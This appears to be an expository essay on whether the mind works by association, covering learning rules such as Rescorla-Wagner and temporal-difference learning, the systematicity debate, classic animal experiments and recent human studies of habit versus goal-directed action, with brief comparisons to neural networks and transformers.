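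The Rescorla-Wagner rule also has clear failures. If an animal hears a tone many times with no consequence, it is later slower to learn that the tone signals food. The early tones should change nothing under the rule, because the animal expected no outcome and none came. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals pay more attention to cues that predict well and less to those that don't. This explains the slow learning, but Pearce and Bouton judge that experiments have given contradictory results on whether attention to good predictors rises. Most rival theories keep the prediction error and change other parts of the rule.

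### Learning across time

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event with an outcome at the end. Life does not come in trials, and the things people do often pay off only after several steps. Braun (2020), in *Lecture 9*, a course in theoretical neuroscience, writes the prediction error as δ = r − v, the reward received minus the reward expected. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton published in 1988, adds one term:

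δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the stored value of the present situation, V(s′) is the stored value of the next one, r is any reward received on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(s). So it does not have to wait for the final outcome to learn, because reaching a better situation than expected raises the stored value of the one before it.

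Suppose Nora's phone buzzes, then shows her sister's name, and then she reads a message worth 1 to her. Let γ be 0.9, the learning rate 0.3, and all initial values 0.

| Message | Value of the buzz | Value of the name |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.657 |
| After very many | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The name gains value just as the bell did. The buzz gains none the first time, because the name that follows it is still worth nothing. The second time, the name is worth 0.30, so the error at the buzz is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, and the buzz gains 0.08. Value spreads backwards one step at a time, from the message to the earliest sign of it.

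This explains second-order conditioning, which was a problem for simpler theories. A dog that salivates to a bell will also come to salivate to a light that has only ever come before the bell, without food. In this theory, the light gains value because it leads to the bell, which already has value. The equation may also describe something in the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed that the activity of dopamine neurons closely matches temporal-difference errors, though whether the neurons signal these errors is still disputed.

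### A stored value and a plan

Nora needs more than the values of situations to choose an action. The simplest solution is to store a value for each action in each situation, adjust it after every result, and usually take the action with the highest value. This is model-free learning, which is roughly Thorndike's law of effect with numbers. In model-based learning, the learner instead stores what each action leads to and works out the values when it has to choose.

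To see the difference, suppose Nora can press a button on a drinks machine for lemonade, which is worth 1 to her, or get water from a tap, which is worth 0.5. The button delivers a can eight times in ten and otherwise nothing. If she learns model-free, the stored value of pressing it settles at around 0.8, which is higher than the value of water, so she presses the button.

One morning a colleague tells her that all the lemonade in the machine has gone off, so it is now worth nothing to her. But the stored value of pressing is still 0.8, because she hasn't pressed the button since. That is more than the tap's 0.5, so she presses. With a learning rate of 0.3, one undrinkable can lowers the value to 0.56 and a second lowers it to 0.39. The tap now has the higher value, so she goes there instead.

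If Nora plans, she multiplies the chance that pressing the button will deliver lemonade by what lemonade is worth to her now. This morning the result is 0.8 × 0 = 0, so she goes straight to the tap. Until the lemonade went off, both methods gave a value of 0.8 and led her to the same button, so an observer could not have told which she was using. This is why psychologists who want to know whether an action is a habit often spoil its outcome and see whether the action continues.

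Planning takes more work at the moment of choice, since the possibilities multiply with each step, and a wrong model leads to bad choices. Model-free learning makes choosing easier but needs a great deal of experience. An early program that reached human level on Atari video games needed 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, for each game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports converging evidence that people use both methods, and that planned actions can become stored routines with practice.

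### Where a network keeps its associations

In a neural network, the strength of each connection between units is a number, called a weight, that multiplies the signal passing through it. Suppose one input unit stands for a light, another for a noise, and one output unit for shock. When both inputs are on, the output is the sum of the two weights. If the output is too low, a common training method called the delta rule raises both weights by a fraction of the error. Siegel and Allan point out that the delta rule is mathematically equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with weights in place of V. The association between noise and shock is the weight between the noise unit and the shock unit, and the network contains no sentence about noises and shocks.

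Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower compared such a network with people in 1988. Their subjects diagnosed imaginary patients who had either a common disease or a rare one. Patients with one particular symptom were equally likely to have either disease, but subjects who saw that symptom chose the rare one more often. The network produced the same error, apparently because its cues compete for strength, as Kamin's noise and light did.

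Larger networks have more layers of units between input and output. Each weight then helps to store many associations, so usually no single connection holds the link between salt and pepper. Some networks can also complete a pattern when given part of it, much as a few notes can bring back a tune. Psychologists and engineers call this associative memory, because part of the content is enough to find the rest without an address.

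Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use a similar operation called attention. At each point in a text, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, a key, for each available piece of the text. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average a third set of lists, called values. If an earlier word matches the query well enough to get a weight of 0.9, its value makes up nine-tenths of the average. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that this calculation has the same form as one retrieval step in a continuous Hopfield network, a modern kind of associative memory.

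That is a good reason to call attention associative retrieval, and the matching is a little like Hume's resemblance. But it does not make a transformer an associative machine in Hume's or Pavlov's sense. Attention can bring together two words that never occurred together in training, and it applies the same procedure to any words, whereas a link between salt and pepper applies only to those two. Training also shapes what counts as a match, so two words may match because of their grammatical roles rather than their resemblance.

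### Is it still associationism?

Scholars disagree about whether prediction errors and planning belong to associationism or replace it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist C. R. Gallistel say they replace it. The original theory was attractive because it was simple. It held that the mind links things that occur together, and that the strength of the link reflects how often they do. But Kamin's blocked rats formed almost no link between light and shock after the two had occurred together eight times. Fodor and Gallistel say that if the theory can explain such results only by adding a calculation of expected outcomes, it loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

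Gallistel also argues that animals do not learn as gradually as these rules describe. He and his colleagues reanalysed records of individual animals and found that most went quickly from hardly responding to responding fully. The usual smooth curve comes from averaging animals that made this jump at different times. This is good evidence that the simple rule, with a low learning rate, does not describe individual animals. It is weaker evidence against associative learning in general, because attention might shift suddenly to the right cue, and because slow learning over many similar problems can enable a network to solve a new one quickly.

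Rescorla, and more recently the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, regard the change as a refinement. Experience still alters the strength of links, and a link still brings about one state from another without a reason. They seem to be right about error correction. It changes the conditions under which a link forms, but the link can be the same bare link as before, so someone who thinks that people are run by bare links can accept error correction without giving up that view.

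Planning is harder to explain by association. A learner that plans needs a model of what leads to what, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, model-based methods are the hardest to reconcile with the old notion of association. Some game-playing programs learn a model from experience and use it to predict the next frames of a game. They learn from associations between actions, observations and rewards, but calling the model a collection of unstructured pairs would be misleading. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, supplied the rules of the game and a search procedure themselves.

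An associationist can still explain the drinks machine. Suppose Nora has a link from pressing to lemonade, with a strength of 0.8, and lemonade now has a value of 0. The thought of pressing brings lemonade to mind, but the thought of lemonade no longer attracts her, so she leaves the button alone. Two links in a row produce the same behaviour as the calculation would. If the button delivers lemonade only when a green lamp is on, she can have a separate link for pressing-while-green, as some associative theorists propose. But the number of such combinations grows very quickly, and it is doubtful that anyone has enough experience to learn a link for each. The associationist also has to explain how understanding a sentence can change what lemonade is worth to Nora, since she heard about the lemonade rather than tasting it.

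Whichever side is right, the claim that threatens Nora's agency is that stored responses or stored values run nearly everything she does, regardless of how much she now wants the results. If chains of links can do everything that planning does, she can be a machine of associations and still act on what she expects and wants. If they can't, people are run by associations only to the extent that they don't plan.

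## The case that thought has structure associations lack

The main rival to associationism agrees that people are mechanisms but disagrees about how the mechanism works. On this account, Nora's thoughts have parts in a particular arrangement, as sentences do, and her brain produces new thoughts by operating on that arrangement. When a colleague tells her that the lemonade has spoiled, she combines this with her belief that the button delivers lemonade and concludes that pressing it is pointless. Cognitive scientists call this computing over structured representations. The best-known version is the language of thought hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor defended in a 1975 book. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the hypothesis holds that most thinking consists of inferences over sentences in an inner formal language, which is different from any language people speak.

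### What a linked pair leaves out

If the thought of birds always makes Nora think of flying, she has a link between the two ideas, but she need not believe that birds fly. Unlike the link, which only makes one idea follow another, the belief attributes flying to birds and so can be true or false. Many English speakers also link pigs with flying, because of the saying "pigs might fly", but they don't believe that pigs fly.

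Strict associationists allow only ideas and the links between them, so they have to explain how believing that birds fly differs from thinking of birds and then of flying. Philosophers call this the problem of predication, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first major discussion of it to Kant. A stronger link between the two ideas doesn't explain the difference, since it only brings the second idea to mind more reliably.

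The problem gets harder when it matters who did what to whom. Anyone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey. Both thoughts involve the same three ideas, so a set of links between Audrey, wronging and Max fits both equally well. Yet the first thought would make Nora cross with Audrey, and the second would make her cross with Max. An associationist can't explain this difference just by the order of the ideas, because "Max was wronged by Audrey" reverses the order of "Audrey wronged Max" and means the same thing.

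In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based an argument about the whole mind on examples like this. They were arguing against connectionists, who think the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They said that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts brings with it the ability to think certain others. They pointed out that someone learning a language from a huge phrase book could memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts, so anyone who has the parts and can combine them can think both.

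They also compared two simple machines. One is a network in which a unit labelled "A and B" excites a unit labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. Both can get from "it is raining and the bus is late" to "it is raining". But the second machine can do the same with any two statements, however long, because its rule applies to the form of the whole expression. The network needs a separate connection for each case and could easily have one without the others.

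A network can still represent both thoughts about Audrey and Max. Its designer could give it one unit for Audrey as wrongdoer, another for Audrey as victim, and so on. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that the designer could just as easily have included only half of these units, so the theory doesn't explain why we never meet people who can think only one of the two thoughts.

The objection depends on thought being systematic, which some philosophers deny. The evidence that human thought is systematic comes mostly from language and introspection. Fodor and Pylyshyn had less evidence when they extended the claim to animals. They said that if animal thought were not systematic, you might be able to teach an animal to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never one in which a triangle is larger than a square. They were willing to bet that animals are not like this, but did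 not test it.

Researchers have looked for structure in young children's thinking without relying on what the children say. In one experiment, an experimenter hides one sticker in a pair of cups on the left and another in a pair on the right, then shows the child that one of the left cups is empty. The other left cup must contain a sticker. A child who avoids the empty cup and otherwise picks at random will choose it one time in three, whereas a child who reasons by elimination will always choose it. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey reported in 2016 that children aged three to five chose it more often than chance, but that children of two and a half did not. This is good evidence that three-year-olds think with something like "or" and "not", but researchers still dispute whether infants and animals do.

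### Can a network have structure?

Robert Rescorla thought that conditioning could itself produce complex structures. He reported in 1988 that animals trained with a compound of two stimuli had formed a representation of the whole compound and linked that to other things, rather than storing the compound as two separate links. But an animal might be able to represent one compound but not the one with the parts reversed, so compounds alone don't explain why people can think both thoughts about Audrey and Max. They would explain it if the animal built them from parts it could rearrange, but Fodor and Pylyshyn said this ability was missing.

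Networks have a better answer. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, argue that a concept is a vector, or list of numbers, and review ways of encoding structure in such lists. One of these, tensor product coding, uses a vector for each person and a vector for each role. The network multiplies each person's vector by the vector for their role and adds the results. With the simplest possible vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), it gets four numbers for each thought:

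| Thought | Audrey × wrongdoer | Audrey × victim | Max × wrongdoer | Max × victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audrey wronged Max | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Max wronged Audrey | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the network only added Audrey's vector to Max's, it would get (1, 1) for both thoughts. Including the roles gives each thought a different result, and the network can find the wrongdoer by multiplying that result by the vector for the wrongdoer role.

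One procedure makes every combination of person and role, even for someone the network has only just encountered. This distinguishes the columns from the separate units for Audrey as wrongdoer and Audrey as victim, which look similar but left systematicity unexplained. A network that can form one of the two thoughts with this procedure can also use it to form the other.

Designing such a code by hand doesn't show that a network could learn to generalise systematically. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long series of small invented languages. Researchers call this meta-learning because practice on many related tasks teaches the network how to learn the next one. In one task, "zup" meant a yellow circle, "lug" a blue circle and "lug fep" three blue circles. The learner then had to work out that "zup fep" meant three yellow circles. The network did about as well as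 people on problems like this, though it failed on some sentences with more complex structures than it had practised.

Their result undermines the old claim that networks cannot generalise systematically. It is weaker evidence about why people do, since the network learned to do so from training tasks that required it. People might be systematic for a similar reason, if growing up among speakers gives them enough practice of the right kind.

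*Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma that connectionists still face. If their networks can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought, they aren't an alternative to one. Piantadosi and colleagues present vectors as a way to combine the strengths of both traditions, and say their proposal is about how people represent concepts and compute with them, not only about how neurons carry this out. The claim that threatened Nora's agency was about bare links, but on either view a mind that can keep track of who wronged whom contains more than those.

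### Sentences nobody has said before

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Chomsky attacked the most ambitious attempt to explain language by conditioning. Skinner had described speech as responses controlled by stimuli and maintained by reinforcement. Chomsky mainly objected that these terms have a clear meaning when a rat presses a bar for food but lose it when Skinner applies them to conversation.

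Skinner said that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person could have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, or asked whether anyone remembered last summer's camping trip. Skinner would then have to say that some other property of the painting controlled the response. If we can identify the stimulus only after we hear the response, we can't use it to predict what anyone will say. Skinner also held that a person or thing controls the use of its name, but Chomsky had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having been stimulated by either.

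Chomsky thought that reinforcement had become just as vague. Skinner wrote that readers who live centuries later may reinforce a writer, and that people talk to themselves because it is reinforcing. Chomsky replied that, when the term is used this broadly, "X is reinforced by Y" means only that X wants or likes Y. D'Holbach's talk of the strongest motive was vague in the same way.

Chomsky acknowledged in a footnote that conditioning can affect speech. If an experimenter says "good" each time someone uses a plural noun, the person will use more plural nouns, usually without noticing. But this effect explains very little of what people say.

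Chomsky's own proposal started from the fact that people constantly understand sentences that are new to them. These sentences need not resemble familiar ones in any simple way, and sentences that look alike can differ in structure. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" looks much like "marking papers can be a nuisance", but without "can", the first becomes "struggling artists are a nuisance" and the second "marking papers is a nuisance". He concluded that speakers have internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of their language. Because all normal children acquire one so quickly, he suspected that people are specially designed to do so.

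His criticism of Skinner has held up better than his suggestion about children. Language models now write grammatical English after training on text, though nobody gives them the rules of grammar. Piantadosi and colleagues take this as evidence that vectors can capture at least some of the structure of language. But the leading models train on far more text than any child hears, so they don't show that children learn the same way. They don't support Skinner's view either, because we can't explain their output without describing the complicated internal states that training produces.

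Children learn words quickly too. They know around 6,000 by age six, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the 1970s Susan Carey showed children two trays that differed only in colour and asked for "the chromium tray, not the red one", using "chromium" to mean olive green. All the children handed over the right tray, which they could have done by ruling out the red one. When she tested them later in other settings, more than half remembered which colour the word meant. Later experimenters found that children learn new facts just as quickly.

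This is a problem for the idea that links form gradually, and for the idea that learners merely copy patterns in their experience. A new word could refer to a tray's colour, its shape or the tray itself. Carey's wording gave the children a strong hint, but adults don't always give one. Psychologists have therefore suggested that children bring assumptions of their own, for example that a new word names a whole object or that each thing has only one name. What infants say also differs from what they hear. Their first hundred words are mostly nouns, although their mothers repeat common verbs more often than common nouns. Infants also leave out "the", although they hear it all the time.

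Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that networks can also learn a word from a single example. They used no more child-directed language than a child might hear and built in no explicit assumptions of this kind. However, they trained the networks specifically on learning words. Slow learning might prepare children for fast learning in the same way, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Mazes, maps and sickness

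Experiments with rats also gave evidence against simple associationism. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze every day. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. The third group made many wrong turns for ten days but improved sharply once food appeared. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, rats that had explored without food afterwards ran the maze at least as quickly as rats that had always been fed. Ormrod (2008) concludes that they must have been learning just as much as the fed rats before the food appeared. Tolman thought that a rat could learn without reward, and that reward affected whether it used what it had learned. He called this latent learning.

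Some defenders of reinforcement replied that exploring rewards a rat by satisfying its curiosity. Chomsky pointed out that this makes the theory empty if the only evidence for the curiosity is that the rat learned something. But there is other evidence for curiosity, since monkeys will work at a task just to look out of a window for thirty seconds. Besides, latent learning is evidence against the law of effect rather than against associations in general. A rat could link each corner of the maze with the next one even if it never found food.

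Tolman's shortcut experiment is a better test of whether rats learn only a chain of links. He and his colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), rats that had learned only which movements led to food should have taken path 9 or 10, the closest to the old route, while rats that knew where the food was should have taken a path such as 6, which pointed towards it. More rats chose path 6 than any other path, but they were still a minority. A lamp near the food may also have guided them, so the experiment is weaker evidence than popular accounts suggest.

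Tolman called the knowledge that let rats do this a cognitive map. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading his 1948 article as an early work of cognitive psychology distorts it, but the experiment matters whatever Tolman meant by the phrase. An animal with a map can work out a route it has never taken, because positions on the map correspond to positions in the world. A map therefore has structure even though it isn't a sentence, and many defenders of the language of thought accept that minds also use maps and images.

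John Garcia and Robert Koelling studied which things an animal can link. Their 1966 paper, *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, reports an experiment in which rats drank flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. X-rays later made some of the rats ill, while others got electric shocks. The rats that became ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

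Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. One consultant objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment, and Garcia remarked that the consultant apparently thought everyone knew how shock worked. Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968), in *Cues*, ran another test on four groups of rats, using food pellets that differed in size or flavour. The rats linked flavour with illness and size with pain, but not the other way round. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a historical review, notes that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. Other researchers found that rats could learn to avoid a taste even when the illness began twelve hours later.

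A delay that long counts against the idea that two things must occur close together in time to become linked. But none of these results shows that a rat has structured thoughts about what made it ill, because a bare link between taste and nausea would be enough to explain them. People seem to have such links too. If someone eats poisoned fish and is sick, the smell of that fish may keep making them feel ill even when they know the poison was to blame.

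### Learning by being told

Much of what psychologists call conditioning in people may depend on belief. In 2009 Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued that people have no process for forming links that is separate from reasoning. On their view, someone learns that a tone predicts a shock by considering the possibility, checking it against what happens and coming to believe it. This belief then makes them fear the tone.

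The effects of verbal instruction are some of the best evidence for their view. If an experimenter tells people that a shock will follow a tone, their palms begin to sweat at the tone before they have had a shock. If the experimenter says the shocks are over, the sweating usually decreases without the long series of harmless tones that extinction would need. The Rescorla-Wagner rule alone can't explain either change, because it changes a link only after a trial.

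In 1985, Pierre Perruchet found a result that is hard to reconcile with Mitchell and his colleagues' claim that all human conditioning comes from beliefs. People heard a tone, and a puff of air to the eye followed it at random half the time. After several puffs in a row, they expected the next one less, as gamblers expect a run of reds to end. But they also became more likely to blink at the tone. If their beliefs controlled the blinking, they should have become less likely to blink. Recent puffs may make the eye readier to blink, so the result doesn't prove that a learned link between tone and puff was responsible. Still, the claim is probably too strong. There is much better evidence that beliefs can create and remove some conditioned responses.

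Psychologists have had a similar argument about implicit attitudes, which they measure by how quickly people respond rather than by what people say about themselves. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and pictures with two keys. If someone sorts faster when "young" and "good" share a key than when "old" and "good" do, they are counted as having a more positive implicit attitude to the young. Social psychologists have usually assumed that such attitudes are associations, so repeated pairings should change them but giving people reasons should not.

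In 2017, Benedek Kurdi and Mahzarin Banaji compared two ways of changing implicit attitudes. Some participants repeatedly saw members of a group together with pleasant or unpleasant pictures. Others only read that they would see these pairings. Reading the statement changed implicit attitudes more than seeing the pairings did. Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham later compared how associative and propositional theories explain changes in existing attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that these experiments leave very little for associative models to explain.

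An associationist could reply that a sentence about a group and unpleasant pictures also pairs the two, only in words. This reply is less convincing for an experiment by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson. Their participants read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it, and they formed a negative implicit attitude toward him. When they learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire, the attitude became positive. It's hard to see how linking the man with a fire would make anyone like him. The new information improved their attitude because it explained why he had broken in. But the participants had only just read about this man, and an attitude that someone has held for twenty years may be harder to change with an explanation.

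### Why the wiring doesn't settle it

It is tempting to think that people must be associative machines because the brain is a network of neurons whose connections change with experience. But a machine can work with things that its basic operations don't include. Piantadosi and colleagues give the example of a computer that can add and multiply only whole numbers. To handle fractions, it can store 1/2 as the pair (1, 2) and 1/3 as (1, 3), and add them by the rule

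(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd).

This gives (1 × 3 + 1 × 2, 2 × 3) = (5, 6), or 5/6. The computer can add fractions, even though someone who examined its processor would find only operations on whole numbers.

In the same way, a network of associative connections can run a mind that operates on sentence-like thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this, as do many other defenders of structured thought, who think the brain is such a network. Conversely, most artificial neural networks run on ordinary computers, but this doesn't make them reason by applying rules to sentences.

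Evidence from the brain can still help if it shows how brain states represent things. If thoughts have parts, the same brain state should represent Audrey whether she is the wrongdoer or the victim. In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned people while they read sentences such as "the truck hit the ball". Activity in one part of the left temporal cortex reflected what did the hitting, and activity in a neighbouring part reflected what was hit. This is roughly what we would expect if the brain keeps track of roles, though it fits both role vectors and a language of thought.

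C. R. Gallistel doubts that the brain stores memories by association at all. With Adam King, he argues that animals remember quantities that the strength of a link can't record. A rat that learns that food follows a tone also learns how long the delay is, and scrub jays remember how long ago they hid different kinds of food. Many histories of pairings and rewards could leave a link equally strong, so the brain couldn't recover the length of a delay from the link's strength. Gallistel thinks the brain needs a memory from which it can read numbers, as a computer can, and that this memory may lie in molecules inside neurons.

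This is a good argument against storing a delay in the strength of a single connection. It is weaker against networks, because many connections together can store information that no single one could. Most neuroscientists still think that changes in the connections between neurons are the main physical basis of memory. But Gallistel is right that animals remember durations and distances, and a theory in which they store only the strength of associations leaves these out.

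## How much of what people do is habit

People who can think structured thoughts may still do most things through simple links between cues and movements. Nora can understand that the lemonade has gone off and still reach for the button. Psychologists have studied how often this happens in two ways, and their results seem to conflict. They have found it surprisingly hard to get people to form habits in the laboratory. But people asked about an ordinary day say that habit started about two-thirds of what they were doing.

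Here, a habit is a response that a cue triggers through a stimulus-response link, regardless of how much the person now values the outcome. In everyday speech, the word means anything someone does regularly. If Nora checks the forecast every morning because she wants to know whether it will rain, that is a habit in the everyday sense but not in the sense used here.

### Two tests for a goal

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for judging whether an animal acts for a goal. Its behaviour must depend on a belief that the action will bring about a certain outcome (the belief criterion) and on a desire for that outcome (the desire criterion). Nora's trips to the drinks machine meet the first if she would stop on learning that the button no longer works, and the second if she would stop on learning that the lemonade has gone off. Neither criterion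 depends on what the agent is made of, so researchers can apply both to a rat, a person or an AI system.

Behaviour can look purposeful without depending on what it achieves. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where the food bowl moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast. Running towards the food drove it away, so a chick had to walk away from the food to reach it. The chicks presumably wanted the food, but they kept running towards it.

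Contingency degradation tests whether an animal presses a lever because it believes pressing will bring food. An experimenter trains the animal to press for food, then starts giving it food just as often when it doesn't press. Pressing no longer gets it any extra food, so an animal acting on the belief should slow down. A habitual animal should carry on, because food still follows many of its presses and keeps the link between lever and pressing strong.

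Outcome devaluation is the more common test. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then let the rats eat pellets until they are full, or make them sick after eating some. When the rats return to the lever, it no longer delivers pellets. If it did, a rat could learn from each pellet that pressing now had a bad result, just as Nora could learn from undrinkable cans even if she chose only by stored values. Without pellets, the rat can press less only by combining what it knows about the lever with how it now feels about the food. A rat that does so meets both criteria.

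Moderately trained rats pass this test, but heavily trained ones often don't. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that when a food had come to make rats ill, those that had earned it 100 times pressed a lever for it less, but those that had earned it 500 times did not. The extra practice seemed to have turned an action into a habit. According to *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, prevents this change, so the rats keep adjusting to the food's value however long they train.

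Practice does not always have this effect, even in rats. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training if they had learned to choose between two responses that each earned a different food.

A pass is also easier to interpret than a failure. Someone who keeps pressing may have a habit, but they may also still want the outcome, or may never have learned which response produces it. This is a minor problem with rats that have been sick, but it became a major one when psychologists started testing people.

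### Trying to create habits in the laboratory

After only moderate training, people behave much as rats do. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment in which Valentin and colleagues taught people two actions that earned two different foods, then fed them one of the foods until they would eat no more. The participants then chose the action that had earned that food less often, even though neither action produced anything any longer.

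In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues tested the effect of longer training. Participants lay in a brain scanner and earned two kinds of snack by pressing keys when they saw certain abstract images. Sixteen trained on one day and fifteen on three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. Afterwards, those with one day's training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days' training went on pressing. This was the first, and for years the only, demonstration that practice could turn a person's action into a habit.

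Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to get a similar result. In the first experiment, a white rectangle on the left or right of a screen warned 74 Cambridge students of a mildly unpleasant shock to the wrist on that side, which they could avoid by pressing a foot pedal. Some had two practice trials with each rectangle and others thirty-three. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes and told the students that this wrist was safe. A student with a habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist anyway. The second experiment replaced the shocks with loud noises, the third used rewards that people later learned had lost their value, and the last two repeated Tricomi's task. More training did not produce stronger habits in any of the five experiments.

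The samples were large enough to make this hard to dismiss. Sixteen people in total should usually have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one Tricomi's team found, and de Wit and colleagues planned for at least 24 in each group. A separate experiment on avoidance, in *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, also found that five times as much training made no difference, though all the training took place in one session.

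Eva Pool and colleagues then ran Tricomi's experiment at several sites, and Rani Gera and colleagues repeated it in a scanner. Both teams found that people trained for one day and people trained for three reduced their pressing by similar amounts. But most people in both groups hardly changed their pressing, and a minority accounted for the average drop. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a single day, so further training can add little.

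If this is right, the failures to find an effect of training would be evidence that people form habits very easily. That would support the view that cues control most of our behaviour.

### Did they still want the snack?

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it during the test, so someone who felt full could keep earning snacks for later. Others may have thought they were supposed to collect as much as possible, or may have pressed out of boredom. In an earlier experiment, smokers kept working for cigarettes after smoking their fill because they knew they would soon want another.

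To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. They recruited 123 students in Málaga, who pressed keys to win pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount. One group trained for two blocks on a single day and the other for twelve blocks over three days. The researchers excluded sixteen people who had not learned which image went with which prize, leaving 107. The students then read on the screen that there was a crisis and that getting gold would now reduce their money. They rated how pleasant they found each prize and went back to pressing the keys, which no longer produced either prize.

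People trained for one day and people trained for three both pressed much less for the gold. A statistical analysis classed 71 people as more sensitive and 36 as less sensitive, based on how far they had adjusted. The more sensitive group included 40 of the 52 people trained for three days and 31 of the 55 trained for one. So longer training went with fewer apparent habits, which is hard to explain if habits form on the first day and then persist. Most of the 36 less sensitive people had also cut back somewhat. A few of them never pressed for gold in the test, and looked insensitive only because they had pressed so little beforehand.

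The people who adjusted least also tended to dislike the gold least. The correlation was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When the team reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments, they found the same pattern for the snacks, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. They conclude that most of the apparent habits were attempts to get something people still wanted.

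These numbers don't fully support that conclusion. A correlation of 0.32 means that the pleasantness ratings account for only about a tenth of the differences in how people adjusted. The ratings are a rough measure, so the real relationship may be stronger, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the apparent habits. The team also had no comparison group that ate snacks in the usual way, so other differences between the experiments might explain why their participants adjusted more. Still, their explanation fits the effect of training better than the idea that habits form in a day does.

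*Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (2026) reports that, among 199 people, including psychiatric patients, activity in this region during early learning predicted who would later fail to adjust when an outcome was devalued. The region is roughly the human counterpart of the one that rats need for habits. The finding suggests that some people are prone to habits from the start. But the study identified habitual people by a devaluation test, so if some of them still wanted the outcome, the brain activity may have predicted their continued desire for it rather than habit.

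### Changing what a response achieves

The experiments described so far made an outcome less attractive. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) kept the reward attractive and changed what people had to do to get it. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

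Each participant saw a shape on the screen and could press a key once a second. During training, a press had a 60 per cent chance of producing coins, and waiting produced none. Over three days, participants practised with one shape about four times as much as with another. In the test, a press still had a 60 per cent chance of producing coins, but waiting had a 90 per cent chance. Someone who pressed every second for two minutes could expect about 72 rewards, while someone who never pressed could expect about 108. The table gives the share of seconds in which participants pressed, before and after the change.

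| Experiment | People | Less practised shape | More practised shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 88% → 36% | 90% → 38% |
| Second | 57 | 88% → 63% | 92% → 62% |
| Third | 147 | 91% → 38% | 91% → 40% |

The extra practice made almost no difference. The first experiment gave weak evidence that people were slower to stop if their first test used the more practised shape. The team designed the third experiment to check this with a larger sample and found no sign of it.

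Many people did keep pressing, especially in the second experiment, but they tended to be the ones who thought pressing still helped to produce coins. They were wrong, but pressing because of a false belief is still acting on a belief.

This test is weaker evidence for goals than devaluation is, because people continued to receive coins during it. Someone who learned only by stored values could also start pressing less after finding that waiting paid better. The experiments do show that several days of practice did not make people slower to change their behavior.

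### Half a second to decide

Habits appear more reliably when people have to hurry. Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught people which response to make to each of four images, over either one session or four days. They then swapped the correct responses for two of the images and controlled how much time people had to prepare each response. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, people often gave the old response, and those who had practiced for four days did so more often than those who had practiced for one session. When people had more time, the extra practice made no difference.

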